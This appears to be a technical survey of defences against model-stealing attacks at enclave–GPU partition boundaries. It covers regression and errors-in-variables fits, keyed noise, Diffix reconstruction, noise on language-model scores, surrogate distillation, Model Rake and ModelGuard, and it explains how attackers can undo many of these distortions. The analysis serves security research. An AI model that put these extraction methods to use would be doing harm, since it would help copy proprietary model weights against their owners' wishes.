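Take one output w·x of a shielded layer, and add a distortion e that may depend on the input x in any way. If the inputs average zero and have covariance Σ, least squares settles on w + b as the observations accumulate, where

b = Σ⁻¹ E[x e]

and E denotes an average over inputs. This b is the row of weights that best predicts the distortion from the input. The distortion therefore splits into b·x and a remainder u that is uncorrelated with the input. The remainder averages out. The attacker can't separate b·x from w·x, so it stays in the estimate for good.

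The honest user's mean squared error is bᵀΣb + E[u²], and the lasting error of the attacker's copy is bᵀΣb. The copy therefore ends up at least as accurate as the released output on inputs like those the attacker recorded. Against least squares, a defender can at best make the two errors equal, which requires u = 0, meaning that the distortion is a linear function of the input.

A constant shift protects the weights even less. If the enclave adds the same number to an output every time, an attacker who fits one extra unknown recovers the weights exactly, with the shift as a separate constant. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, a statistical theory of defences for services that answer queries, count such a shift as a defence because the attacker learns the function and the shift together, so the copy's error stays about as large as the users' loss. But many language models have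 layers with no added constant, and an attacker who knows this can delete the fitted constant and keep the true layer.

### Perturbing the input

Grana (2020), in *Perturbing Inputs to Prevent Model Stealing*, proposed a distortion with a lasting effect on the weights. He considers a cloud service that answers a query x with α + βx. Before computing, the service replaces x with x + γ(x + λε), where γ and λ are constants and ε is a fresh random number with mean zero and variance one. The answer becomes

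α + (1 + γ)βx + γβλε.

The attacker's estimated slope converges to (1 + γ)β, which is off by βγ. If x averages zero, the mean squared error in the answer is (βγ)²(Var x + λ²).

Suppose β = 2, γ = 0.1, λ = 0 and x has variance one. The service computes 2.2x, so the attacker finds a slope of 2.2 after any number of queries. Every honest user also gets 2.2x instead of 2x. The 10% error in the weight causes a 10% error in the slope's contribution to the output, which is a distortion ratio of 0.01. The bell-curve formula gives the same ratio for rounding at between 4 and 5 bits.

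Setting λ = 1 in this example doubles users' squared error and does not increase the attacker's lasting error. Grana shows that it increases the attacker's error in small samples, but with normally distributed inputs the increase in squared error is only about 1% after 100 queries, which a device generating 20 tokens a second supplies in five seconds. He also favors a positive λ because it hinders an attacker who wants to replicate the perturbed service and gives an attacker who wants β another unknown to guess.

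When inputs are correlated, the defender can distort the weights an attacker recovers with less loss of accuracy. Suppose two weights both equal 1, and their inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If the service raises one weight by 10% and lowers the other by 10%, the errors mostly cancel and the mean squared error is 0.002. Raising both by 10% would give 0.038. The attacker recovers 1.1 and 0.9, so each weight is still off by 10%, but the mean squared error is a nineteenth as large. However, real inputs seldom vary in the direction of this error, so the wrong weights reduce the accuracy of the attacker's copy as little as they reduce the accuracy of the service.

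Non-linear functions can also reduce the accuracy lost to distortion. Logistic regression converts α + βx into a probability, and the conversion curve is nearly flat for large values. For α = 2, β = 3 and x = 2, raising the slope by 10% changes the probability from 0.9997 to 0.9998. Grana finds that the error in the probabilities is negligible overall, although he expects the size of this effect to vary between models. The attacker can convert the probabilities back and recover the distorted slope of 3.3. A copy with that slope gives the same probabilities as the service, so it loses equally little accuracy.

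### Undoing the shift

The random term in Grana's scheme also reveals the size of the shift. The term's standard deviation is βγλ when β and γ are positive, and the attacker can measure it from the scatter around the fitted line. An attacker who knows λ can divide the scatter by λ to get βγ, then subtract that from the fitted slope. With λ = 1 in the example above, the slope is 2.2 and the scatter is 0.2, so the true weight is 2.2 − 0.2/1 = 2. (Grana's proposition omits the division by λ, but his proof includes it.) If γ could be negative, the attacker has two candidates, 2.0 and 2.4, and needs other information to choose between them.

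Grana concludes that λ must stay secret and expects a careful defender to randomize both constants. But the constants can't change with every query. If γ varies around zero from one query to the next, the errors average out like any other noise, so the defender has to keep one γ for a long time.

With λ = 0 there is no scatter to measure, but an attacker who has the public model that the maker started from can estimate γ by comparing the fitted table with the public weights. If one γ applies to the whole layer, the fitted table is 1 + γ times the true one, and the comparison gives γ almost exactly. If each of 4,096 inputs has its own γ, the attacker must find 4,096 factors, each scaling one column of weights. With 4,096 outputs and a private change that altered the weights by a random 1%, the comparison determines each factor to within about 0.02%. The maker can prevent this comparison only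 by training from scratch.

### Noisy copies of a clean input

So far the attacker has known the layer's exact input. Suppose instead that the enclave computes an activation x, uses the clean value in its own next layer, and releases only the noisy value x + u because the GPU needs the activation for another computation. The noise affects the GPU's part of the computation but not the shielded layer, so the attacker records the layer's correct output and a noisy version of its input.

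Statisticians call this problem errors in variables. Let the weight be 2 and let the clean inputs be 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the outputs are 2, 2, −2 and −2. The attacker sees noisy inputs of 1.2, 0.8, −0.8 and −1.2. The least-squares slope is the sum of the products, 8, divided by the sum of the squared inputs, 4.16, which is 1.92. The noise has spread the inputs out without changing the outputs, which flattens the line. In general, as *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) sets out, the slope shrinks by the factor

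Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(u)) = 1/(1 + r).

An r of 0.04 shrinks every estimate by about 4%, and an r of 1 halves it. More observations don't help.

Correlation between inputs makes the shrinkage worse. If only one input is noisy, its shrinkage factor depends on how much of its variance can't be predicted from the other inputs. With a correlation of 0.9, that is only 19%, so for r = 0.04 the factor is 0.19/0.23, or 0.83 instead of 0.96. The weights on the clean inputs become biased too. For a whole layer with noise variance s² on every input, the attacker's table converges to WΣ(Σ + s²I)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. With r = 0.04, the estimate shrinks by 4% along a direction with average variance and by 80% along one with a hundredth of that variance.

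An attacker who knows the noise variance s² can reverse this bias by subtracting s² from the measured variances of the inputs and recomputing the fit. An adaptive attacker is assumed to know s². Otherwise, as *Estimation in linear errors-in-variables models with unknown error distribution* (2018) notes, the usual corrections require that the variance can be estimated, which takes extra data when the inputs and errors are both Gaussian. The device's owner can get that data by running the same text twice. If the noise is drawn afresh each time, the difference between the two recordings has variance 2s². The correction also amplifies random errors, by a factor of about five in the direction that shrank by 80%, so the attacker needs more observations there.

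The defence weakens further when a few hidden variables drive the activations. *Causal Inference with Noisy and Missing Covariates via Matrix Factorization* (2018) proves that measuring many noisy variables of this kind greatly reduces the bias in the attacker's estimate. This should help an attacker only modestly in a language model, since the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B used about 90% of its dimensions.

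A more direct method works when the noisy value is the output of a shielded linear layer whose input the attacker can read. The attacker first fits that layer, as in the ordinary regression attack, then uses the fitted layer's predictions in place of the noisy recordings. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, 413,697 observations reduce the noise variance in the predictions to 1% of that in the recordings. Using these predictions as inputs to the next fit shrinks the estimated weights by about 0.04% instead of 4%. This method would not work for a block with several non-linear layers.

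### Noise fixed by a key and the input

A defender can also make the noise a secret function of the input. The enclave seeds the noise with the output of a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to turn any input into a number that looks random to anyone without the key. The same input always gets the same noise, so repeating a query gives the attacker no new information. Different inputs get noise that looks unrelated.

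Repetition was never the attacker's best method, however. Suppose an attacker makes n queries to a layer with d inputs and fresh noise of variance s², sending each input m times and averaging. The regression formula gives a prediction error of

s²d/(n − m(d + 1)),

which is smallest when m = 1. *CREDIT* (2026) reports the same pattern in experiments on copying classifiers, where repeated queries used up the attacker's budget without meaningfully improving the copy. Keyed noise is uncorrelated with the input for all practical purposes, so b is zero and the noise averages out across inputs exactly as fresh noise does. The surrogate still overtakes the released output after 2d + 1 observations.

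The nearest real test involved Diffix, a commercial product from Aircloak that answers counting questions about a database of confidential records. It adds what its designers call sticky noise to the answers. Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) explain in *When the Signal is in the Noise* that part of the noise depends on a hash of each condition in the question, combined with a secret value, and part depends on which people the question covers. Asking the same question again therefore returns the same answer. But adding conditions that didn't change a question's meaning produced fresh noise. They used this to infer private attributes of at least 93% of the people in four datasets, with accuracy between 93.3% and 97.1%.

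In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) asked Diffix 3,500 different questions, each counting how many of a nearly random subset of bank clients had a certain loan status. Diffix added noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each answer. They then found the set of zeros and ones that fitted all the answers with the smallest total error, which gave the correct status of all 73 clients in the range they targeted. The attack also made no mistakes on ranges of 110, 130 and 142 clients.

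This is a regression attack with the clients' statuses in place of the weights. If the noise is independent between questions, least squares would leave a typical error of about 0.14 in each status, and rounding to 0 or 1 would remove nearly all such errors. Neural network weights are rarely zeros and ones, so an attacker at a partition boundary usually could not round this way and would get close estimates instead of exact values. Aircloak later said it had fixed the weakness by restricting its query language, but Cohen and Nissim had not examined the new restrictions. An enclave that has to process ordinary text cannot restrict its inputs in an equivalent way.

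Small changes to an input are another way to defeat keyed noise. *QUEEN* (2024) describes existing attacks that send several slightly altered versions of one image and average the answers. An attacker who can write the enclave's input could do the same by changing one activation in its sixth digit, which would draw fresh noise and leave the true output almost unchanged.

### Keyed noise on a language model's scores

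In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) tested adding keyed noise to a language model's scores for each possible next token. The noise was meant to stop the attack that Carlini and colleagues used to measure the size, or dimension, of a model's internal vectors. The method borrows from watermarking, which slightly alters a model's choice of words so that its owner can later recognize the text.

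The watermark that Boyle and colleagues started from seeds its noise with the last few tokens. An attacker could append the same tokens to every prompt and get the same noise each time, which doesn't hide the dimension. They therefore seed the noise with a keyed hash of the last internal vector, which an outsider can't easily hold constant while varying the prompt.

They found that adding noise directly reduced quality because it reordered the most likely tokens. Instead, they multiply each prompt's scores by a random factor between 1 and 4, apply softplus, log(1 + eˣ), and then add the keyed noise. Softplus squeezes low scores towards zero, hardly changes high ones and keeps the order. The table gives their results for Mistral-7B, which has internal vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Perplexity is measured on the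 generated text with a larger model, so small differences mean little.

| Change to the scores | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity | Did a tested attack find the dimension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78% | 3.40 | Yes |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1, on 25% of scores | 55.28% | 3.58 | No |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1, on 50% of scores | 53.65% | 3.74 | No |
| 2 added to 50% of scores | 49.28% | 4.49 | No |
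| Softplus only | 57.78% | 3.26 | Yes |
| Softplus, then 1 added to 25% of scores | 56.67% | 3.35 | Approximately |
| Softplus, then Gaussian noise on 25% of scores | 56.55% | 3.37 | No |

The last setting lowers accuracy by 1.2 points and withstood every attack tried. How much simple additive noise degrades performance depends heavily on the model. On GPT-2, adding Gaussian noise to a quarter of the scores raised perplexity from 19.3 to 31.6.

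The attacks were principal component analysis (which looks for a sudden drop in the strength of successive directions), a version that averages up to 50 sets of scores, a version designed for sparse errors, and attempts to invert softplus. Averaging around 40 sets defeated independent noise, but averaging 50 did not defeat keyed noise. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of keyed noise, because the attacker had to average over different prompts in that case, which also blurs the scores. Boyle and colleagues leave open whether averaging more sets would defeat keyed noise.

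These attacks all try to find the dimension, and none fits weights or trains a copy. At a partition boundary the dimension isn't secret, because the device's owner can count the numbers in an activation. Finding it from scores also requires detecting the model's weakest directions, which a little noise can hide, whereas a regression attack gets most of its accuracy from the strong ones. If an enclave held only the last layer of Mistral-7B and released all its scores with the additive noise, an attacker who could read the layer's input would, after 8,193 observations, have more accurate estimates of the true scores than the released ones. For the softplus version, the attacker would have to fit the softplus curve and one unknown factor per prompt, using 32,000 scores per prompt. That looks feasible, but nobody has tested it.

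### Distortion designed against a known attack

Theorists have looked for distortions that hurt the attacker more than the users. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) shows that flipping a classifier's answers with a constant probability does not work and argues that the change should depend on the input. Wang and colleagues tailor the distortion to the attacker's method.

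The Order Disguise defence targets an attacker who fits polynomials of several degrees and uses a standard criterion to choose between them. It adds a pattern from a polynomial of higher degree than the true one, so the attacker chooses too high a degree and fits a curve that has large errors on new inputs. In simulations with a quadratic function, with the users' loss held equal, it was the only defence tested that gave the attacker a larger error than the users.

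This kind of distortion depends on knowing the attacker's method and seeing all the queries before answering any of them, but a language model has to release each token's activations before it generates the next token. An attacker at a partition boundary also knows that the layer is linear, so they cannot choose the wrong degree for their model. On the recorded inputs, the total squared error of a least-squares copy can never exceed that of the released outputs, whatever the distortion. On new inputs from the same Gaussian distribution, even a distortion designed with knowledge of every query could make the copy's squared error at most about 1.23 times the users' error, given 100 observations per input dimension. Collecting that many observations for a layer with 4,096 input dimensions takes 5.7 hours of generation.

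Wang and colleagues prove a similar limit for attackers who predict from the nearest recorded examples. No defence can raise such an attacker's error beyond the order of the users' loss. The researchers also tested a classifier of hateful comments that shifted all its answers towards the most common class, and the attackers' copies put nearly every comment in that class. But these attackers did not know about the shift, and an attacker who did could subtract it.

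### Copying the function that users are served

A distortion with a lasting effect amounts to serving a different model. If the enclave holds W and its distortion adds Bx, it behaves exactly like an enclave that holds W + B. W stays protected because the maker never deploys it, but the attacker gets W + B, the model that customers pay for. Grana concedes that unlimited queries would let an attacker approximate the perturbed service, and he excludes attackers who want only its predictive power.

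Most attackers, like those Zhou and colleagues consider, probably want a copy that predicts well. The shrunken weights in the errors-in-variables problem don't hurt such an attacker if the copy will also receive noisy inputs, because, as *Causal Dantzig* (2017) points out, the smaller coefficient by definition gives the best linear prediction from the noisy measurement.

Watermarking provides some evidence that networks can copy keyed distortions. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) trained students to imitate a watermarked model's token probabilities, and the students learned to generate watermarked text. This does not require giving the students the key. If a distortion is too irregular for a student to learn, it acts as noise in the training data and averages out.

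Biasing the attacker's estimate protects the exact changes made by fine-tuning, with little loss of accuracy. Suppose fine-tuning changed a public layer's weights by 1%, and the maker adds a fixed random B of the same magnitude as that change. For well-spread inputs the distortion ratio is about 0.0001, close to that of 8-bit rounding, so users would hardly notice. An attacker who subtracts the public weights gets the private change mixed with an equal amount of random error, and further observations on that device can't separate them. This could matter to a maker who fears that the exact change would reveal something about the training data, but it doesn't stop someone who wants a working copy. If the maker gives every device its own B, an attacker with ten devices can average the ten recovered weight tables and reduce the variance of the error to a tenth.

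An inherited distortion may also help a model's maker identify a copy. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, trained 1,200 students on a watermarked model's reasoning and tested whether the students' outputs carried traces of the secret key. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, they detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. These watermarks appear in text and leave the teacher's average token probabilities unchanged, so the result is only an analogy for activations. An attacker who fits weights directly could also remove a simple pattern, such as a scaling of columns, by comparing the fitted weights with the public model.

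## Distillation from distorted activations

Regression can't recover a block of several layers with non-linear functions between them, and most cryptanalytic attacks on such a block fail when its outputs are coarse. An attacker who only wants a working copy can instead train a surrogate to imitate the block. Training tolerates much more distortion than those attacks because it fits many outputs at once and doesn't need any one of them to be precise.

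### Training a surrogate on noisy outputs

Let f be the function that the shielded block computes, and suppose the enclave releases y = f(x) + e, where e is fresh noise with mean zero and variance s². The attacker records many pairs of x and y and sets up a network g, ideally with the same layout as the block. For a batch of recorded inputs, they compute g(x), measure its squared distance from y, and change the weights of g slightly in the direction that reduces this distance. They repeat this until the distance stops falling. For any given g, the average squared distance is

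E‖g(x) − y‖² = E‖g(x) − f(x)‖² + E‖e‖².

The cross term is zero because the noise averages to zero for every input. The last term doesn't depend on g, so the network that best predicts the noisy outputs also best predicts the clean ones. With few observations, a large network can memorize the noise. The attacker can detect this by holding back some observations, and stop training when the error on them begins to rise.

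The standard large-sample theory of non-linear regression gives a rough estimate of how many observations this takes. If the block has p weights and m outputs, and training finds the best fit, the surrogate's squared error per output is about s²p/(nm) after n observations. For a single layer with d inputs, p is dm and the formula gives s²d/n, which agrees with the regression result when n is large. A feed-forward block with a width of 4,096, an inner width of 16,384 and three weight matrices has about 201 million weights, so its surrogate should match the accuracy of the released output after about 49,000 observations, or 41 minutes at 20 tokens a second. With so few observations the formula underestimates the number needed (a single layer needs about twice as many as it predicts), so an hour or two is a better guess.

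The weak point is the assumption that training finds the best fit. Unlike solving a regression, training a deep network proceeds by small steps and can end with a mediocre surrogate, even with clean data. There is no theory for predicting how far the surrogate for a given block will fall short of the best fit, so the resources an attacker needs have to be measured experimentally.

Noise hurts kink-finding attacks more than distillation because they compare outputs at closely spaced inputs. Suppose a block computes max(0, x), which has a kink at zero, and the enclave adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker compares the output at 0 with the average of the outputs at −0.01 and 0.01. The difference is 0.005, but the noise in the comparison is about 0.12, so the attacker would need about 600 repetitions to average the noise down to the size of the difference. With inputs of −1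 and 1 instead, the difference is 0.5, and one comparison is enough to see it.

Distillation trains a surrogate by adjusting all its weights at once to fit outputs at widely spaced inputs, so it can use output differences too large for noise to hide. Cryptanalytic attacks can't space their inputs as widely because they must avoid crossing other kinks. The surrogate also doesn't need to match the victim's weights, since many different sets of weights compute nearly the same function.

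### Noise and pruning in split learning

The closest experiments are in *Model Rake*, which studies companies that train a model together without sharing their data. Each of four clients holds different columns of the same table, for example one bank's records and another's on the same customers. A client runs its columns through its own three-layer network and sends the resulting activations to a server, which computes the prediction with the remaining layers. To copy the clients' layers, the server queries the system with auxiliary records, which make up 10% of the dataset, and trains a surrogate for each client to reproduce that client's activations. It then attaches the surrogates to its own layers.

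This resembles a partition boundary, with the client in place of the enclave. The attacker knows the inputs, records the activations and already has the later layers. The experiment tested Gaussian noise on the activations, pruning (setting the smallest activations to zero), and noise in the gradients that train the clients' layers. The table below gives the results, in percent, on Covertype, a seven-class task of predicting forest type from map data. The last two columns are for a surrogate with five layers instead of three.

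| Defence | Model's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity | Surrogate's accuracy, 5 layers | Fidelity, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.41 | 78.99 | 93.08 | 79.46 | 98.69 |
| Noise on activations | 75.66 | 72.82 | 86.19 | 75.46 | 95.12 |
| Pruning | 78.19 | 76.49 | 88.67 | 77.09 | 98.19 |
| Noise on gradients | 77.96 | 78.51 | 92.79 | – | – |
| Two models (Rake) | 80.34 | 36.87 | 34.15 | 38.42 | 37.32 |
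| Two models, two surrogates | 80.34 | 33.32 | 30.53 | 37.27 | 37.68 |

Noise lowered accuracy by 4.75 points for honest users and 6.17 points for the three-layer surrogate. The larger surrogate lost only 4.00 points and ended within 0.2 points of the defended model. The three-layer surrogate's extra loss was therefore due to its size, which the attacker can choose. With gradient noise, the surrogate was more accurate than the model it copied.

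Noise did a little better on the other three classification tasks. On data from particle collisions, it lowered the model's accuracy from 79.97% to 78.55% and the surrogate's from 79.84% to 74.65%. On bank customers, the model's accuracy fell from 86.72% to 84.35% and the surrogate's from 86.29% to 81.76%. On types of rice, they fell by 3.8 and 4.5 points. The five-layer surrogate was tested only on Covertype, so it is unclear how much of these gaps would remain under a better attack.

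Noise and pruning protected the clients less as the dataset and the attacker's share of it grew, as expected if averaging over more records reduces the effect of the distortion. The largest experiment gave the attacker only about 60,000 records, as many as a partition boundary would expose in 50 minutes of generation.

Two differences limit the comparison. The experimenters tuned the noise over standard deviations from 0.0001 to 10 but didn't report the chosen level relative to the size of the activations, so the results can't be matched to a known distortion ratio. The server's layers also appear to have been trained on the noisy activations, so a surrogate that feeds them inherits any damage the noise did during training. In a partitioned language model, the GPU's layers usually come from ordinary training, so a surrogate that averages out the noise should beat the defended system by more.

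### Two models chosen by a secret hash

*Model Rake* proposes Rake, a defence that gives each client two networks instead of one. A secret hash function always assigns a given record to the same network. During training, one penalty makes the two networks' activations point in different directions, and another makes activations from the same network point in similar directions. The server's layers learn to work with both networks. Training took 7–10% longer, and accuracy on Covertype fell by less than 0.1 points.

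A surrogate fitted to all the records faces two conflicting sets of answers. *Model Rake* proves what happens when both networks are linear, with weights A₁ and A₂. The surrogate's weights A then satisfy

A(Σ₁ + Σ₂) = A₁Σ₁ + A₂Σ₂,

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the sums of xxᵀ over the records that each network handles. If these are equal, A is the average of A₁ and A₂, which may work badly even though both originals work well. Suppose one network doubles its input and the other reverses its sign. The attacker sends 1, −1, 2 and −2, and the hash assigns the positive numbers to the first network and the negative ones to the second. The outputs are 2, 1, 4 and 2. Least squares gives a slope of 0.5, the average of 2 and −1, and it fits neither network.

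An attacker can also use the same outputs to defeat the defence. Dividing each output by its input gives 2, −1, 2 and −1, so the attacker can sort the records into two groups and fit each group exactly. Because the hash assigns records at random, each network has learned to handle any record, and the server's layers accept activations from either. The attacker therefore needs a copy of only one network and doesn't need the hash.

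*Model Rake* includes an attacker who knows there are two networks and trains two surrogates, but doesn't know which records went to which network. That attacker reached 33.32% on Covertype, and 51.03%, 58.83% and 57.02% on the other three tasks, which is little better than guessing between two classes. The paper doesn't explain how this attacker divided the records between the surrogates, and it doesn't describe any attack that sorted the activations by similarity. If the division was random, both surrogates would converge to the same average, which would explain why the second one helped so little.

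An attacker should be able to sort the activations into their two groups easily because the training penalties push the groups apart. With those penalties, the ordinary surrogate reached 36.87% on Covertype, compared with 59.95% without them. Until someone tests a sorting attack, the lower figure applies only to an attacker who doesn't sort the activations.

The 37% figure is also lower than any boundary defence can guarantee, because the server computes the final predictions itself. It could ignore the activations and train an ordinary classifier on its 60,000 records and their predicted labels, which would almost certainly do better.

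An enclave could hold two versions of its secret block in the same way. This would double the enclave's memory use and roughly double the number of observations an attacker needs once they have sorted the observations by version.

### The black-box floor in numbers

In the 2023 and 2024 partition benchmarks, attackers' surrogates were far more accurate than surrogates trained on labels alone. In the 2024 benchmark, *TEESlice*, surrogates of partitioned models were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as this baseline. Surrogates of fully exposed models were 4.57 times as accurate, so the weakest partition design protected almost nothing. The attackers used the exposed weights and ignored the activations crossing the partition boundary, so distorting those activations wouldn't change these results.

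The floor in these benchmarks assumes that the attacker sees only labels and makes few queries. Zhang and colleagues support the first assumption with a survey of 24 popular Android apps covering eight kinds of task, in which every app returned only a label. The second assumption is less realistic, because their limit for CIFAR-10 is about 500 images, which a device that classifies 30 images a second can process in 17 seconds.

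The floor, the accuracy an attacker can reach from labels alone, is much higher with more queries. In *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024), attackers sent 50,000 images and kept only the predicted labels. Their best surrogate reached 86.2% on CIFAR-10, where the victim scored 93.7%. The comparable floor in the 2023 benchmark was 19.9%, although the networks were different. A perfect copy of the victim would be only 1.09 times as accurate as the label-only surrogate, and a boundary defence can protect at most that difference. On CUB200, a harder task with 200 bird species, the label-only surrogate reached 53.3% and the victim 82.2%, a ratio of 1.54.

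A defender who relies on the boundary needs to measure the floor for the actual model, using as many queries as the device's owner can make.

### Distorting the final predictions

Some defences try to lower the floor itself by distorting the probabilities that a model returns. Most research on training a surrogate on deliberately distorted outputs concerns these defences, and it includes attackers who adapt to the distortion.

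Tang and colleagues tested several of these defenses on image classifiers. Each had to keep the most likely class unchanged, so the defended model lost no accuracy, and could change the probabilities by at most about 1 in total, out of a possible 2. Reverse sigmoid and MAD distort the probabilities in ways intended to mislead a surrogate in training. ModelGuard-W solves an optimization problem to find the most misleading distortion within the limit. ModelGuard-S rounds the whole list of probabilities together, replacing each group of similar predictions with one representative.

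Tang and colleagues tested attackers who knew the defence. The strongest attacker applied the defence to many candidate predictions, kept those that would produce the answer it had received, and trained the surrogate on their average. To make the search feasible, Tang and colleagues drew the candidates from around the true prediction. A real attacker wouldn't know the true prediction, so this attack may be somewhat stronger than one in practice. The table gives the accuracy (%) of the best surrogate from any attack.

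| Defence | Caltech256 | CUB200 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's own accuracy | 85.7 | 82.2 | 75.1 | 93.7 |
| None | 83.0 | 71.3 | 66.0 | 87.9 |
| Reverse sigmoid | 82.8 | 71.4 | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| MAD | 82.8 | 71.2 | 65.3 | 87.2 |
| Rounding to one decimal place | 81.8 | 66.3 | 64.8 | 87.4 |
| ModelGuard-W | 80.8 | 67.7 | 62.5 | 85.6 |
| Label only | 75.8 | 53.3 | 61.2 | 86.2 |
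| ModelGuard-S | 75.2 | 55.6 | 59.7 | 85.4 |

A weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Against ModelGuard-W, a surrogate trained directly on the distorted answers reached 56.0% accuracy on Caltech256 and 32.1% on CUB200, while the adaptive attacker reached 80.8% and 67.7%. Rounding each probability to one decimal place lowered the best surrogate's accuracy by between 0.5 and 5 points. Only ModelGuard-S remained effective, and it did about as well as returning the label alone.

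ModelGuard-S keeps a list of representatives for each class and answers with the first one close enough to the true prediction. Choosing the nearest one instead would leak information, because the answer to a repeated query would change if a closer representative had joined the list. Tang and colleagues tested the nearest-representative rule by sending the same 50,000 queries twice. On Caltech256, 2,335 answers changed, and averaging the two answers to each of those queries brought the attacker's estimates of the true predictions about a third closer to the truth.

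They left random noise out of the comparison because an attacker can average it away by repeating queries. *Dynamic Neural Fortresses* (Luan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes random perturbation as a baseline. It lowered one surrogate's accuracy from 87.4% to 84.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.7% to 41.7% on CIFAR-100, while the victim lost 0.9 and 1.5 points. But the noise mostly distorted the probabilities, so a different attack that used only the labels still reached 84.0% and 72.4%, within 0.7 points of its accuracy without noise.

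### A model trained to mislead its copies

*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues, 2023) found that quantized classifiers, whose weights and internal values are rounded for speed, are as easy to copy as the originals. It proposed DCP, which distorts the output probabilities with a simple formula. *DivQAT* (Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu, 2025) builds the defence into the training of the quantized model. It minimizes the usual classification loss minus α times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the quantized model's probabilities are from the original model's. A larger α makes the probabilities differ more but reduces accuracy further.

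The next table lists error rates in percent, first for the victim and then for its surrogate. The attacker trained the surrogate on the probabilities the victim returned for 50,000 real images.

| Images | Ordinary quantized training | With DCP | With DivQAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.5 / 20.4 | 15.6 / 24.2 | 20.0 / 23.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.3 / 58.5 | 36.4 / 65.3 | 42.4 / 65.3 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 7.2 / 50.2 | 7.2 / 51.7 | 6.9 / 52.0 |
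| House numbers (SVHN) | 5.8 / 9.2 | 5.8 / 18.4 | 9.3 / 21.0 |

The *DivQAT* paper puts the largest loss to the defender at 3.66 points, but this compares the defended model with the original unquantized one. Ordinary quantized training is the fairer comparison, because it is what the maker would otherwise use, and there the loss is 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the defender lost more than the attacker did. DCP gave the attacker about the same error on three of the four datasets and cost the defender almost nothing. (The traffic-sign results for two different methods of plain quantization agree to the second decimal place in all three attacks, so one set may be a copying error.)

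DivQAT did far more damage to the two attacks that generate their own images, using 20 million queries, than to the one that trains on real images. On house numbers, the error of their surrogates rose from under 7% to 84% and 92%. These two attacks estimate how the victim's output responds to changes in the input, so they depend on small differences between outputs, as the cryptanalytic attacks do. None of the three attackers tried to undo the distortion. DCP's formula comes from reverse sigmoid, which the adaptive attack of Tang and colleagues defeated almost completely, so DCP's advantage may not last either.

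### Giving worse answers to unfamiliar inputs

Luan and colleagues instead make the model answer suspicious queries badly. They add small classifiers at several depths of a finished network, and each input passes through the network until one of these classifiers is confident enough to answer. Training encourages inputs like the model's training data to exit late, when the features are informative, and unfamiliar inputs to exit early with a poor answer.

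The defence cut the accuracy of a surrogate trained on the victim's probabilities from 55.5% to 15.3% on CUB200 and from 87.4% to 53.9% on CIFAR-10. The victim's own accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.1% on CUB200 and from 94.9% to 94.3% on CIFAR-10. When the attacker had only labels, the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell much less, from 84.7% to 76.5%. Luan and colleagues report that the defence also worked against attackers who copied its early-exit design and its training loss.

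The defence depends on the attacker's queries being recognizably different from a customer's. In one test, about 55% of the attacker's generated images left at the first exit. Luan and colleagues also tested an attacker who starts with some data of the same kind as the victim's. The surrogate then reached 40.6% from probabilities and 44.2% from labels, lower than with the other defences they compared. They did not test an attacker with a large supply of ordinary inputs, which a device's owner has.

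### What carries over to a partition boundary

Distortions that looked effective against a surrogate trained directly on the altered answers lost most of their effect once the attacker accounted for them. This is the main result that carries over to activations. An attacker at a boundary can account for distortion too, and gets more data. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, 50,000 queries to the Caltech256 model returned 12.8 million probabilities. The same number of tokens through a layer of width 4,096 returns about 205 million activations. The surrogate also only has to imitate a block rather than learn a whole task.

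These defences reduce accuracy little when applied to a classifier's output, but they can reduce it much more when applied to exposed activations. A user of a classifier often needs only the most likely class, so a defence can change the probabilities a great deal without changing any answers. A GPU that has to continue the computation multiplies every activation by further weights, so an error can ruin the result even if it leaves the largest activation in place.

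ModelGuard-S, the only distortion in the table that withstood the adaptive attack, fails at a boundary for a different reason. When no representative on its list is close enough to a new prediction, the defence releases that prediction exactly and adds it to the list. This is rare for a classifier because its predictions resemble one another, and Tang and colleagues saw the list grow only slowly after the first 4,000 queries. But an activation vector has thousands of coordinates, and two unrelated vectors usually differ by about twice their variance. With a tolerance small enough to keep the network accurate, such as r = 0.04, the defence would almost never find a match, so the enclave would release nearly every activation undistorted.

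The accompanying theory doesn't guarantee protection either. Tang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the attacker's error in recovering the clean predictions, which depends on how uncertain the attacker remains about them. That uncertainty is large if each prediction is a separate unknown. But when a boundary exposes a linear layer, one weight matrix determines all the outputs, so each new observation also reduces the uncertainty about earlier outputs. After enough observations, the limit falls to zero. The same reasoning applies to a block of several layers, since it also has a fixed number of weights, but the attacker still has to find those weights by training.

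Early exits would offer little protection at a boundary, because the defence is designed to answer the owner's everyday text well, and each answer gives the attacker another observation to train on.

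## Distortion compared with masks that the enclave removes

A mask can be large because the enclave subtracts its effect afterwards, whereas a distortion has to stay small because nobody removes it. Masking barely reduces accuracy, and an attacker learns nothing from the masked values, however many they record. But it takes computing time in the enclave, and in 2026 researchers broke several designs that had avoided most of that time.

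### Mask, offload, restore

Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, used masks to let a GPU run a network's linear layers without seeing the user's data. To compute Wx, the enclave draws a random vector r and sends x + r to the GPU, which returns

W(x + r) = Wx + Wr.

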